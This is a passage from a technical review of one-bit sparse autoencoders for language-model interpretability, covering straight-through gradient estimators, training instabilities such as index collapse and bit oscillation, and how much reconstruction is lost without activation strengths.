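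Top-k also makes features flip in pairs. A selected feature switches off when another feature's pre-activation overtakes its own, rather than when its own reaches zero, and the other feature then switches on. Whether the swap helps depends on the difference between the losses with one or the other on. Let feature A have $|d|^2 = 4$ and $d \cdot r = 3$, where $r$ now leaves out both A and the runner-up, B. Switching on A alone changes the squared error by −2. A should keep its place if switching on B instead would change the error by −1, but B should replace it if the change would be −3. The estimator's calculation for A doesn't include B, so in both cases it gives A a slope of +2 and lowers its pre-activation.

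The sigmoid's derivative is largest at zero, but the boundary between on and off lies near the $k$-th largest pre-activation, which varies by token. If that pre-activation is 3, the sigmoid derivative at the boundary, without temperature, is about 0.045. On another token the boundary may lie near 5, where the derivative is about 0.007. The sigmoid then multiplies the encoder's gradient by about a seventh as much on the second token as on the first, even if its features are just as close to switching on or off.

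Cancellation fails because unselected features receive no gradient, not because features compete. Suppose the backward pass also gave the runner-up its slope, and A and B were so close that each was ahead on half of the relevant tokens. When A is on, the estimated effect of favouring A over B is A's on-slope minus B's off-slope. When B is on, it is A's off-slope minus B's on-slope. The average of the two equals the true difference in squared error between having A on and having B on, whatever the angle between their decoder vectors. In principle, a top-k binary coder could therefore recover the cancellation by using a window centred on the selection boundary that passes gradients to features on both sides. Quirke and colleagues do not report trying this. Their GroupMax variant trains with the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which replaces the hard choice with a noisy, graded one.

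### What theory proves about bias and descent

A biased gradient can still reduce the loss as long as it points within 90 degrees of the true gradient. Most of the theory is about when this holds.

Shekhovtsov and Yanush analyse randomly sampled bits. They prove that if the loss is multilinear, the correct factor can be replaced with any other positive one, including the identity, and small enough steps will still not raise the expected loss. The choice between sigmoid and identity, and the choice of temperature, would then affect only the speed and noise of training. If the loss is not multilinear, following the estimator may lower the expected loss with one substitute and raise it with another. Without further assumptions, they can guarantee that the estimator gives the right direction only if each average slope is larger than a bound on how quickly that slope changes as the bit moves.

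They also show that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of bits. They trained text autoencoders with codes of 8, 64 and 256 bits and compared each estimator's gradient with a nearly exact reference, an unbiased estimate averaged over 1,000 samples. With few bits, the biased estimators' gradients consistently pointed in wrong directions, but all of these estimators became more accurate as the code grew. Using a deterministic step or the identity gave a larger error than sampling the bit and keeping the sigmoid factor. When they switched from a biased to an unbiased estimator after 1,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell rapidly, which they attribute to an accumulated systematic error that was easy to correct. They still conclude that biased estimators can perform significantly better than unbiased ones, at least up to that point.

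The proof does not cover a trained one-bit sparse autoencoder, despite its thousands of bits, because it assumes a randomly initialised decoder in which each bit contributes a small part of the output. Shekhovtsov and Yanush claim the benefit only "at least at initialization". In a trained sparse coder, few features are on and each contributes a lot. By the calculation above, $|d|^2$ then equals the average of $d \cdot r$ over a feature's active tokens, so the error is as large as the average true effect, however many features the dictionary holds. Both one-bit designs also use a deterministic step, for which the guarantees are weaker.

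Yin and colleagues analyze a deterministic step in a network small enough to solve exactly. The network applies the same weights to several patches of Gaussian input, passes each result through a step at zero, and sums the resulting bits using a second set of weights. It is trained with squared error to match another network of the same form. They compare three substitutes for the step's derivative: the identity, the derivative of the ReLU (1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones), and the derivative of a ReLU clipped at 1 (1 only between 0 and 1). With either ReLU version and a small enough learning rate, the expected loss falls with every update and training converges, though possibly to a saddle point or a poor local minimum. With the identity, training can be unstable near some local minima because the gradient estimate need not be zero there.

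The ReLU result is relevant to the top-k binary coder because the ReLU's derivative also gives gradients only to units that are on. These one-sided gradients can evidently reduce the loss even though their errors do not cancel token by token. However, the proof depends on averaging over Gaussian inputs, its network has no competition between units, and it does not cover the sigmoid derivative. In image classification experiments with 2-bit and 4-bit activations, Yin and colleagues found that both the identity and the plain ReLU drove deeper networks away from good minima, and that the clipped ReLU was the most reliable.

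Work from 2025 and 2026 removes some of these idealisations. The 2019 proof assumes unlimited data, whereas *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) gives sample sizes that suffice for a two-layer binarised network with Gaussian inputs of dimension $n$. The number of samples needs to be proportional to $n^2$ if the weights are averaged over training, or to $n^4$ if the final weights are used. With noisy labels, training repeatedly reaches the optimal binary weights and then leaves them. This resembles the one-bit calculation, in which a bit in the right state gets pushed out of it, although here the weights are binary. In the paper's experiments, the guarantees failed for more general input distributions. Language model activations are not Gaussian, so none of these results applies to them directly.

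*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) analyses the whole course of training in the limit of very many dimensions, where training follows a deterministic differential equation. The error on new data plateaus and then drops sharply, and the length of the plateau depends on the range of values that the quantiser covers. A flat loss curve early in training is therefore weak evidence that the estimator has failed. The paper also calculates how far the final model remains from its unquantised counterpart.

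The identity version, which fares worst in the 2019 analysis, does better in a different setting. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies a two-layer network with binary activations that learns to classify examples under the hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers. In what Ying calls the saturated-output regime, with weights that start at zero, the identity estimator is exactly stochastic subgradient descent on the convex loss

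$$\max(0,\; -y\,u \cdot x)$$

where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, and $u$ is a single vector that summarises the first layer. So here the coarse gradient does belong to a function, and a familiar one: it is the loss that the perceptron's learning rule minimises. Ying derives a bound on the excess error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, after $n^2$ steps. The result depends on the hinge loss, and an autoencoder's squared error has the curvature in $b$ that causes the trouble in the first place.

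Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, define a general family of estimators that includes many existing methods, and derive the members with the least variance under explicit limits on the bias. These new estimators outperformed existing ones in training variational autoencoders with discrete codes, which are probably the closest relatives of a one-bit sparse autoencoder in this literature. Both kinds of autoencoder reconstruct their input from a discrete code, but the variational ones sample that code at random, and nothing in their standard form keeps it sparse.

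## What training with the estimator costs in practice

Both groups got their one-bit coders to train, but not at the first attempt. Quirke and colleagues report that training was unstable until they set the sigmoid's temperature to 2. They also report that binary autoencoders collapsed under the standard optimiser, a second gradient estimator failed with top-k, and some coders had many dead features. Cho and colleagues report oscillation late in training when they leave out their entropy loss.

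### Index collapse and the optimiser

Index collapse happens when an encoder uses only a few entries of its dictionary. The term comes from vector quantisation, and *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) shows how fast collapse can happen. In an image network whose codebook started from k-means clusters, every entry was in use at first. After one update fewer than half were in use, and the share then fell towards 1%, with the encoder learning to choose among the few that remained.

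In a top-k coder, collapse means that nearly the same $k$ features are selected on every token. The other features get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it does not push them back into use. Collapse harms a binary coder more than a continuous one. If the same 32 features are on for every token, a binary coder outputs one constant vector, while a continuous coder can still vary its output in up to 32 directions by changing the features' strengths.

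Quirke and colleagues saw near-complete index collapse when they trained binary autoencoders with Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks. They switched to a schedule-free version of Signum. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, its update is

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

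where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Signum, as *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) writes it out, keeps only the first average and uses only its sign:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\text{sign}(m)$$

Every weight with a nonzero average therefore moves by exactly $\eta$. The schedule-free version needs no decaying learning rate, and Quirke and colleagues note that its momentum term acts as a running average of the weights.

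Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *SoftSignSGD(S3)*, attribute much of Adam's success to its similarity to sign descent, and its loss spikes to the uncontrolled size of its updates. Updates can be large when a feature has been inactive for a long time, because $v$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, has decayed almost to zero. With the settings that Quirke and colleagues used ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$), the first new gradient $g$ gives $v = 0.001g^2$ and a running average of gradients $m = 0.1g$. The weight therefore moves by 3.2 times the learning rate at once, and by about 32 times in total as $m$ decays. At their peak learning rate of 0.005 for autoencoders, the total is 0.16. A typical entry in a 768-dimensional unit vector is 0.036, so a single gradient could overwrite the feature's direction.

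*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a closely related problem in ordinary sparse autoencoders, called stale momentum. Optimiser statistics go out of date while a feature is inactive, and the oversized updates when it becomes active again can suppress it permanently. SparseAdam, an optimiser designed for sparse activity, substantially reduced the number of dead features.

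That may be why Signum helped, but Quirke and colleagues do not give a reason, and stale statistics cannot fully explain the collapse. They also trained binary skip-transcoders with Adam and do not report collapse in those. The skip-transcoders differed from the binary autoencoders in having a lower peak learning rate (0.003), decoder vectors of unconstrained length, a linear path, and an encoder bias that centres the pre-activations at the start. Centring could matter a great deal, because activation vectors share a large common component. Without centring, features that happen to point along that component can be in the top k on almost every token from the first step. Cho and colleagues also used Adam and do not report collapse, but they used a learning rate of 0.0005 and no top-k, so every feature got a gradient.

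The remedy complicates later comparisons. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary autoencoders were trained with Signum and a constant learning rate, whereas most of the other coders were trained with Adam and a decaying one. A difference between binary and continuous autoencoders on that model could therefore come partly from the optimiser. On SmolLM2-1.7B, both kinds were trained with Signum.

Under both Signum and Adam, the temperature matters mainly because it changes how much each token counts relative to the others. It also scales every gradient by $1/T$, but this leaves Signum's step unchanged and Adam's almost unchanged. If the temperature of 2 divides the pre-activation, a token with a pre-activation of 5 gets 28% of the weight of a token at the threshold, up from less than 3% at a temperature of 1. The encoder then learns from many tokens besides the few near zero, which would plausibly make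 training steadier.

Quirke and colleagues list high counts of dead features in some runs as a limitation that might change their results, and point to the runs with $k = 16$. The usual remedy, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) applies to a variant of top-k autoencoders, is an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Quirke and colleagues do not mention using this loss. In a binary coder, its gradient would also have to pass through the estimator.

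### Gumbel-Softmax and GroupMax

Quirke and colleagues found that they could improve reconstruction by replacing the sigmoid with the Gumbel-Softmax estimator. This method is for choosing one option out of several at random, in a way that still gives a useful gradient. It has three steps:

1. Add independent random noise $G_i$ to the score $\theta_i$ of each option. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which can be generated as $-\log(-\log U)$ with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1.
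2. Pick the option with the largest total. With this particular noise, option $i$ wins with probability $e^{\theta_i} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, the softmax of the scores.
3. For the backward pass, replace the hard choice with a graded one, the softmax of $(\theta_i + G_i)/\tau$, and differentiate that.

Suppose three features have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise happens to be 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.3, so feature 2 wins, although feature 1 would win two times in three. The graded version depends on the temperature $\tau$:

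| Temperature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | almost 0 |
| Hard choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A low temperature brings the graded choice close to the hard one. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains that this lowers the bias of the gradient but raises its variance. Feature 1 was not selected, but its graded value still responds to its score, so it gets a gradient, which it would not under plain top-k.

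Gumbel-Softmax caused instability when Quirke and colleagues backpropagated through top-k. They do not explain why, but the method is poorly suited to top-k. Gumbel-Softmax approximates the selection of one latent, and its graded values sum to 1. A top-k code with $k = 32$ sets 32 latents to 1, so its values sum to 32. A single softmax over the whole dictionary would give those 32 latents an average value of at most 1/32 in the backward pass, compared with 1 in the forward pass.

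GroupMax removes the mismatch. It picks one winner in each of $k$ equal blocks of the dictionary, so its code consists of $k$ separate choices, which is what Gumbel-Softmax handles. These coders trained reliably. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the page for its training library, lists GroupMax as an experimental feature.

GroupMax prevents two features in the same block from being on together. Blocks follow the order of features in the dictionary, which is arbitrary at the start of training. In a dictionary of 32,768 features split into 32 blocks of 1,024, the 32 best features for a token would occupy only about 20 blocks if they were distributed at random. GroupMax would replace the other 12 or so with features from blocks that contained none of the best 32. Training therefore has to move features that occur together into different blocks. The number of possible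 codes also drops, from about $2^{362}$ under top-k to $2^{320}$.

GroupMax does not rule out index collapse inside a block. In *Binary Sparse Codes*, Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) trained an image autoencoder with the same structure, and they warn that a few features in each group may always be selected while the others go unused. They added a penalty that encourages equal average use of the features in each group. A stronger penalty spread selection more evenly but worsened reconstruction. Quirke and colleagues do not report needing anything similar.

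### Three phases and a late oscillation

Cho and colleagues tracked training on artificial data. They drew $r$ perpendicular directions in 2,048-dimensional space and made each vector by adding up a random subset of them. With $r = 2$ there are four possible vectors, so two bits are enough to tell them apart.

Without the entropy and covariance penalties, training went through three phases. First, the reconstruction loss fell quickly while the entropy of the code stayed fairly high. Then the entropy dropped sharply to near zero while the loss stayed low, although nothing in the loss rewarded this. Finally, both oscillated within a narrow range. With the penalties, loss and entropy fell steadily together and the oscillation disappeared. Larger values of $r$ made the unpenalised runs more complicated, and the penalties smoothed those as well.

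The bit-flipping derived earlier could explain the oscillation. Research on networks with rounded weights has documented the same behaviour. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) reduces it to the problem of finding the integer closest to 0.7. The estimated gradient is $\text{round}(w) - 0.7$, which pushes $w$ up with a force of 0.7 when $w$ rounds to 0 and down with a force of 0.3 when $w$ rounds to 1. Because the gradient is never zero, $w$ keeps crossing the rounding boundary. The two pushes balance when $w$ rounds to 1 on 70% of steps.

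The one-bit feature behaves in the same way. In the earlier example with $|d|^2 = 4$ and $d \cdot r = 3$ (where $r$ is again the residual), the slopes were −6 and +2, so near the threshold the bit would be on for 75% of steps. Its average value over time would be 0.75, the best strength for that feature in a continuous coder, although the bit can only be 0 or 1 at any one step.

*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022) tracked individual weights as they oscillated across a rounding boundary during the last 1,000 steps of training an image classifier. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) derives that such weights gather at the boundaries between levels, not at the levels. According to *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025), earlier work found that oscillation slows convergence. Oscillation can also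 spread. In the 2026 paper's second example, one oscillating weight adds a lot of variance to the gradient of another. In a one-bit coder, every flip changes the residual for the other features.

The same mechanism may drive the last phase in Cho and colleagues' runs, but this is conjecture, supported by the oscillation of the entropy. The entropy depends only on the bits, so if it oscillates by more than the variation between minibatches, bits must be flipping. The artificial data also make flipping more likely, because with only four distinct vectors the pushes from different inputs have little chance to average out.

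There are two reasons to doubt it. First, Cho and colleagues use the length of the error as their loss, not its square, so the gradient does not shrink as the error does. With a fixed learning rate, that alone could keep the decoder moving around a good solution and make some bits flip. Second, the entropy penalty is extremely weak. For a feature that is on for one of the four vectors, the penalty's slope is about 0.0000003, compared with up to 1 for the reconstruction loss if the decoder vector has length one. The covariance penalty can be larger because it sums over many pairs, but it is still small. Penalties this small can hardly stop bits from flipping when the reconstruction loss is causing the flips. They could settle the spare features, which number in the thousands when the data have two directions, because the reconstruction loss barely depends on those features and Adam turns a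 tiny but steady gradient into full-sized steps. Counting flips per feature, with and without a decaying learning rate, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

Cho and colleagues also switch on the entropy penalty only after the first quarter of training (500 of 2,000 epochs by default, and 50 of 200 on language model activations). They do not say why, but the formula suggests one reason. The penalty for a feature that is on for a share $p$ of the batch is $-p \log_2 p$, which rises until $p$ is about 37% and then falls. In a new encoder with no bias, features are on about half the time on average, so applying the penalty from the start would push many of them towards always being on.

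### Thresholds that settle in the wrong place

Top-k fixes the number of active features, whereas training determines it in the entropy-trained binary autoencoder and in JumpReLU autoencoders, whose thresholds are trained through a straight-through estimator. Experiments on JumpReLU show that training can easily produce the wrong number.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a 2026 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares three runs of the same JumpReLU recipe that differed only in precision. Each run had a target of 100 active features per token. The full-precision run ended with 17.32. Storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits gave 69.76, and also using random rounding gave 86.29. This difference was not visible in the training loss.

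The cause was the thresholds, which start low and have to rise to switch features off. The 8-bit averages made their steps about 13 times smaller. In a shorter run where only the thresholds got full-precision averages, the count was 27.13, compared with 19.59 for the full-precision run and 331.28 for the 8-bit run at the same length. This explanation is based on one seed. The fault is in the rounding, not the estimator, and precision is not the only thing that affects the count, since the full-precision run was the furthest of the three from its target.

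Noise has a similar effect. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), JumpReLU autoencoders with a target of 256 active features had only 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. Top-k autoencoders kept the same number of active features at every noise level. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an autoencoder with the wrong number of active features learns the wrong features.

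Neither one-bit design has a learned JumpReLU threshold, so these numbers do not apply directly to either. The entropy-trained binary autoencoder is more vulnerable than the other design because only weak penalties limit its count.

### Compute

The estimator adds almost no computation to a training step, because it needs one forward and one backward pass, as ordinary gradient training does. Quirke and colleagues estimate that all their experiments, binary and continuous, took 500 hours on A100 GPUs, with another 100 for preliminary work. A training run took 3 to 15 hours on a machine with four or eight GPUs. Collecting interpretability statistics took about an hour per model.

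Cho and colleagues do not report how many hours training took, but their settings imply a very different schedule from that of Quirke and colleagues. They passed 6.6 million activation vectors through the autoencoder 200 times in batches of 512, for a total of 1.3 billion vectors and 2.6 million updates. Quirke and colleagues used 10 billion tokens in batches of about a million, for about 9,500 updates. Cho and colleagues cite limited compute as the reason they tested only the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2.

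### Later estimators

Newer estimators correct the error that the plain straight-through estimator makes on squared loss. In *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show that the straight-through estimator is a first-order approximation of the true gradient, and derive a second-order one, ReinMax, that adds negligible computation. ReinMax uses Heun's method, which estimates the change in a function between two points from the average of the slopes at both. As *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes, this average is exact for quadratic functions, so ReinMax's errors for on and off bits cancel under squared error.

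ReinMax never computes both slopes on the same sample. It draws the bit at random and weights the slope it finds. For a bit that is on with probability $p$, its formula reduces to a weight of $(1-p)/2$ when the bit is on and $p/2$ when it is off, where the straight-through estimator uses $p(1-p)$ for both. For the feature with slopes of −6 and +2, if it is on 1% of the time:

| Estimator | Gradient if on | Gradient if off | Average |
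|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | +0.020 | −0.059 | −0.059 |
| ReinMax | +0.990 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| Exact | | | −0.020 |

The straight-through estimator's average gradient is three times too large. ReinMax corrects this through rare samples that are 50 times as large as that average, so the sparser the feature, the noisier its gradient. Wang and Bui measured this noise in a small variational autoencoder with a discrete code, where the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. Their two successors to ReinMax, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, lower the variance by averaging over several noise draws. They trained such autoencoders better than ReinMax did, but they have more bias in practice, and the averaging makes them about three times slower than the other estimators.

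Nobody appears to have tried ReinMax or its successors on a sparse autoencoder. GroupMax would be the natural design to try them on, because each of its blocks already picks one winner. The other designs would first need to replace their fixed step with random bits. The exactness would also not extend to the unsquared loss used by Cho and colleagues, who name better gradient estimators as future work.

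### Separating the estimator from the code

Some of these problems would remain even with a perfect gradient. A collapsed binary coder outputs a constant because it has no activation strengths to vary, and two bits that switch on together can overshoot with any estimator. Dead features come largely from top-k and also occur in continuous coders. Sensitivity to the sigmoid's temperature does come from the estimator, as would the flipping of correct bits. Index collapse under Adam seems to require several conditions at once.

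Neither paper runs the ablation that would measure each share. The Gumbel-Softmax variant comes closest, but it changes both the activation function and the estimator. GroupMax allows fewer codes than top-k, so if it reconstructs better, the gain must come from training rather than a richer code. This suggests that training with the sigmoid estimator doesn't reach the accuracy its code allows.

A cleaner test would be to train GroupMax coders with both estimators and the same optimiser. Another would be to freeze a trained decoder and search for the best $k$ bits on a sample of tokens. Any improvement over the encoder's choice would be error from the encoder's feature selection, which better training might reduce. The remaining error would come from restricting that decoder to on/off features.

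## How much reconstruction is lost without activation strength

A one-bit autoencoder can add each feature at only one size, so it would leave some error even if its encoder always picked the best features. Neither one-bit paper gives the expected size of this error. The calculations in the next two parts start from the definitions and do not come from either paper.

### One feature on its own

Take a feature whose direction $u$ has length one and which is active on a share $p$ of tokens. On those tokens its true strength is $a$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A continuous coder can output $a\,u$ exactly. A one-bit coder outputs $c\,u$, where $c$ is the fixed length of the decoder vector. If the bit is on whenever the feature is active, the average squared error per token is

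$$p\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = p\,\sigma^2 + p\,(\mu - c)^2$$

The second term vanishes when $c = \mu$. The best fixed length is therefore the feature's mean strength when active, and the leftover error is the firing rate times the variance of the strength. The feature's energy, meaning the average squared length of its contribution, is $p\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so the share of energy lost is

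$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

This depends only on how large the spread $\sigma$ is compared with the mean.

| Strength when active | Spread divided by mean | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, with a spread of 0.25 in the logarithm | 0.25 | 6% |
| Any distribution with a spread of 30% of the mean | 0.30 | 8% |
| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 0.58 | 25% |
| Positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero | 0.76 | 36% |
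| Exponential | 1.00 | 50% |

Researchers who build artificial data for testing sparse autoencoders choose different distributions of activation strength. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the log-normal in the first row, under which strength hardly affects reconstruction. *SynthSAEBench* draws strengths from a normal distribution, whose mean and spread can differ for each feature, and replaces negative values with zero. A mean of zero gives the 36% in the table. For real language models, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the strengths of a sparse autoencoder feature as covering a very wide range. This suggests that real models are closer to the lower rows, but the paper does not give a number.

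Less reconstruction is lost if the bit stays off for weak activations. By the rule derived earlier for a single bit, an isolated feature's bit should be on only when the feature's strength exceeds half the decoder length. For exponential strengths, the best decoder length rises to twice the mean, so the bit is on only when the strength exceeds the mean. This keeps 37% of the original activations and reduces the energy lost from 50% to 26%. For normally distributed strengths with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the loss falls only from 8% to about 7%. Where strengths vary a lot, squared error by itself therefore favours dropping weak activations, which Quirke and colleagues found hard to interpret. Training may not find this solution, given the errors in the straight-through estimator.

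Published results usually use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the target. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and a constant output equal to the target's average has an FVU of 1. For the single feature, with the bit on at every activation, it is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (1-p)\,\mu^2}$$

For a rare feature, the share of variance lost is almost the same as the share of energy lost. For a feature with exponential strengths that is active on half of all tokens, it is 67%. For a feature that is always active, it is 100%, because a bit that never changes adds only a constant. Dense features therefore lose the most when they become binary. The linear path in a skip-transcoder can make up for this loss, since it can pass on the strength of an always-active feature. It can do much less for a rare feature, because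 it also acts on all the tokens where the feature should be inactive.

With many features, the total leftover error is the sum of $p_i\,\sigma_i^2$, as long as the strengths vary independently. If two features have overlapping directions and tend to be strong on the same tokens, their errors reinforce each other and the total is larger.

### Counting the bits

Counting the codes each coder can produce gives another measure of the loss. There are roughly $2^{362}$ ways to choose 32 active features from a dictionary of 32,768, so the choice of features can carry about 362 bits. Storing each of the 32 strengths in 8 bits adds 256 bits, for a total of 618, so removing the strengths leaves 59% of the code's capacity.

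A binary coder can recover the missing 256 bits in two ways. It can use more active features, since 59 on/off features from the same dictionary carry as much information as 32 features with 8-bit strengths, but a person then has nearly twice as many features to read for each token. Or it can keep 32 active features and choose them from a dictionary 256 times as large, so that each choice carries 8 more bits, but a person then has about 8.4 million features to label.

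These numbers are upper limits. Some features fire much more often than others, so identifying the active ones takes fewer than 362 bits on average, and the strengths do not need all 8 bits either. Bits also differ in how much they improve reconstruction. For example, the first bit of a strength removes far more squared error than the eighth.

### What patching a binary coder into the model costs

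Quirke and colleagues mainly measure performance by the increase in next-token loss. They replace a component's output with the coder's reconstruction, run the rest of the language model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Gao and colleagues explain that squared error is not enough because an autoencoder that misses part of the activation vector may miss the features that matter most for the model's behaviour.

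Binary coders did worse than continuous ones on this measure. The comparison covers layers 9, 18 and 27 of SmolLM2-135M at several values of $k$, with coders trained on 20 billion tokens, twice the paper's usual amount. The published plot shows the increase in loss relative to the original on an axis marked from 0 to 0.06, so the increase is probably a few per cent at most. By comparison, the continuous skip-transcoder on Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.73%.

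A drop of a few per cent can still be serious. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older scale, where 0% is the language model's loss with those activations set to zero and 100% is its original loss. Yet the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

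Quirke and colleagues also report that binarisation increased reconstruction error. They track FVU during training for autoencoders and skip-transcoders at $k$ = 16, 32, 64 and 128, in layers 0, 9, 18 and 27 of SmolLM2-135M, and for skip-transcoders with $k = 32$ in four layers of SmolLM2-1.7B. They publish the results as curves, without a table of values. For the larger model they give FVU and interpretability scores but no next-token loss, so the evidence on next-token loss comes only from SmolLM2-135M.

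All these comparisons use the same $k$ for both kinds of coder, which isolates the effect of removing activation strengths but gives the continuous coder the extra bits counted above. A comparison at equal capacity would match a continuous coder with $k = 32$ against a binary one with $k$ of about 60, close to the $k = 64$ that Quirke and colleagues also trained. The binary coder would be more competitive in that comparison, but it would use more active features per token.

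Fine-tuning might also close part of the gap. Quirke and colleagues found that transcoders can work better inside the language model after fine-tuning with a KL-divergence loss, which penalizes changes to the model's original next-token predictions. They fine-tuned binary and continuous skip-transcoders with $k = 32$ this way for a classification test, but not for the comparison of next-token loss.

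### The baselines behind a more favourable claim

Cho and colleagues conclude instead that their binary model's reconstruction loss does not differ significantly from that of the baselines, but their results do not support this as a general statement. At layer 14 of Llama 3.2-1B, the loss is 0.00003 for the ReLU autoencoder and 0.04 for the binary one, more than a thousand times as much. Elsewhere in the same table, the binary model has a lower loss than some baselines. They also list the remaining reconstruction loss as a limitation and warn that it may degrade performance.

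However, the factor of a thousand does not measure how much reconstruction is lost without activation strength, because the baselines differ in much more than strength. Cho and colleagues trained each baseline with a single default setting and did not match the number of active features.

The ReLU autoencoder had an L1 penalty with a weight of $10^{-7}$. They sum the penalty over the 512 vectors in a batch but average the reconstruction loss, so one unit of strength on an average token costs about 0.00005. That is very little, and the published loss also leaves out the factor for decoder length, so training can avoid even this cost. With so weak a penalty, a ReLU autoencoder of this size can simply copy its input. For each number $x$ in the activation vector, one feature can carry the positive part and another the negative part:

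$$x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Copying 2,048 numbers this way takes 4,096 of the 8,192 features, with about 2,048 of them active on each token. A loss of 0.00003 is more consistent with near-copying than with a sparse decomposition, though the loss alone cannot prove it.

The top-k baseline kept activation strengths but could use only 15 features per token. Choosing 15 of 8,192 features carries about 155 bits, and the strengths add more. The binary model had no limit on its active features and could in principle use all 8,192 bits. If it reconstructs better than this baseline, the likely reason is that it can encode more information about each token, even without strengths.

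The baseline named "Gated ReLU SAE" is also much simpler than a standard gated autoencoder, which normally learns when each feature should switch on separately from how strong it should be. The version that Cho and colleagues describe keeps every pre-activation above 0.5 and sets the rest to zero, using the same fixed threshold for all features and layers. The scale of the activations varies by layer, so the same threshold can be too high in one layer and too low in another. At layer 5 it was evidently far too high, because only 17 of this baseline's features were active often enough to count.

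The loss of the transcoder baseline measures prediction, not reconstruction, and Cho and colleagues do not treat it as a major comparison.

We cannot separate the effect of binarisation from that of sparsity using the current table. A fair test would require training the binary and continuous autoencoders over a range of penalties and comparing their errors at the same number of active features or the same number of bits.

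### More bits per feature

More-bit decoding comes closer to a controlled test, because it keeps the same training method and gives back some of the strength. With $C$ bits per feature, read as one binary number, a feature's value is

$$v = \frac{1}{2^C - 1} \sum_{j=1}^{C} 2^{\,C-j}\, b_j$$

The decoder then adds the feature's vector $d$ multiplied by $v$. When Cho and colleagues used four bits instead of one, the reconstruction error fell 40%, from 0.0110 to 0.0066. The number of active features also fell, from 5,464 to 2,841.

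The four-bit model removes 40% of the one-bit error, but part of that gain could come from its larger encoder rather than from recording strength. The encoder needs a separate output for each bit, so with 8,192 features it grows from 16.8 million weights to 67.1 million. The four-bit model is a one-bit model with 32,768 on/off features and a restricted decoder, in which each group of four features has decoder vectors fixed at 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 of the same vector $d$. An ordinary one-bit autoencoder with 32,768 features could represent everything that the four-bit model can, using an encoder of the same size, but the two were not compared.

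The encoder also cannot use four bits to represent 16 levels of a concept's strength. If the strength rises while everything else in the activation vector stays the same, each pre-activation changes linearly, so each bit switches at most once and the four bits take at most five of their 16 values. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate in the other direction too, because four bits restore less of the strength than the formula suggests.

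### A compression test

Cho and colleagues also tried their autoencoder as a way to compress activation vectors. They averaged each feature over the whole set and rounded the result to 0 or 1. For each vector, they stored only the positions where its code differed from these rounded averages. To rebuild the vector, they flipped the rounded averages at those positions, which recovers the original code exactly, and then ran the decoder. All the error therefore comes from the autoencoder.

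The autoencoders were trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and their compression was tested on 117,864 vectors from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. The test used two weights for the entropy and covariance penalties.

| Layer of Llama 3.2-1B | Squared error, weight $10^{-7}$ | Cosine similarity, weight $10^{-7}$ | Squared error, weight $10^{-9}$ | Cosine similarity, weight $10^{-9}$ |
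|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.681 | 0.004 | 0.748 |
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.760 | 0.052 | 0.809 |
| 11 | 0.049 | 0.800 | 0.099 | 0.831 |
| 14 | 0.092 | 0.816 | 0.030 | 0.860 |

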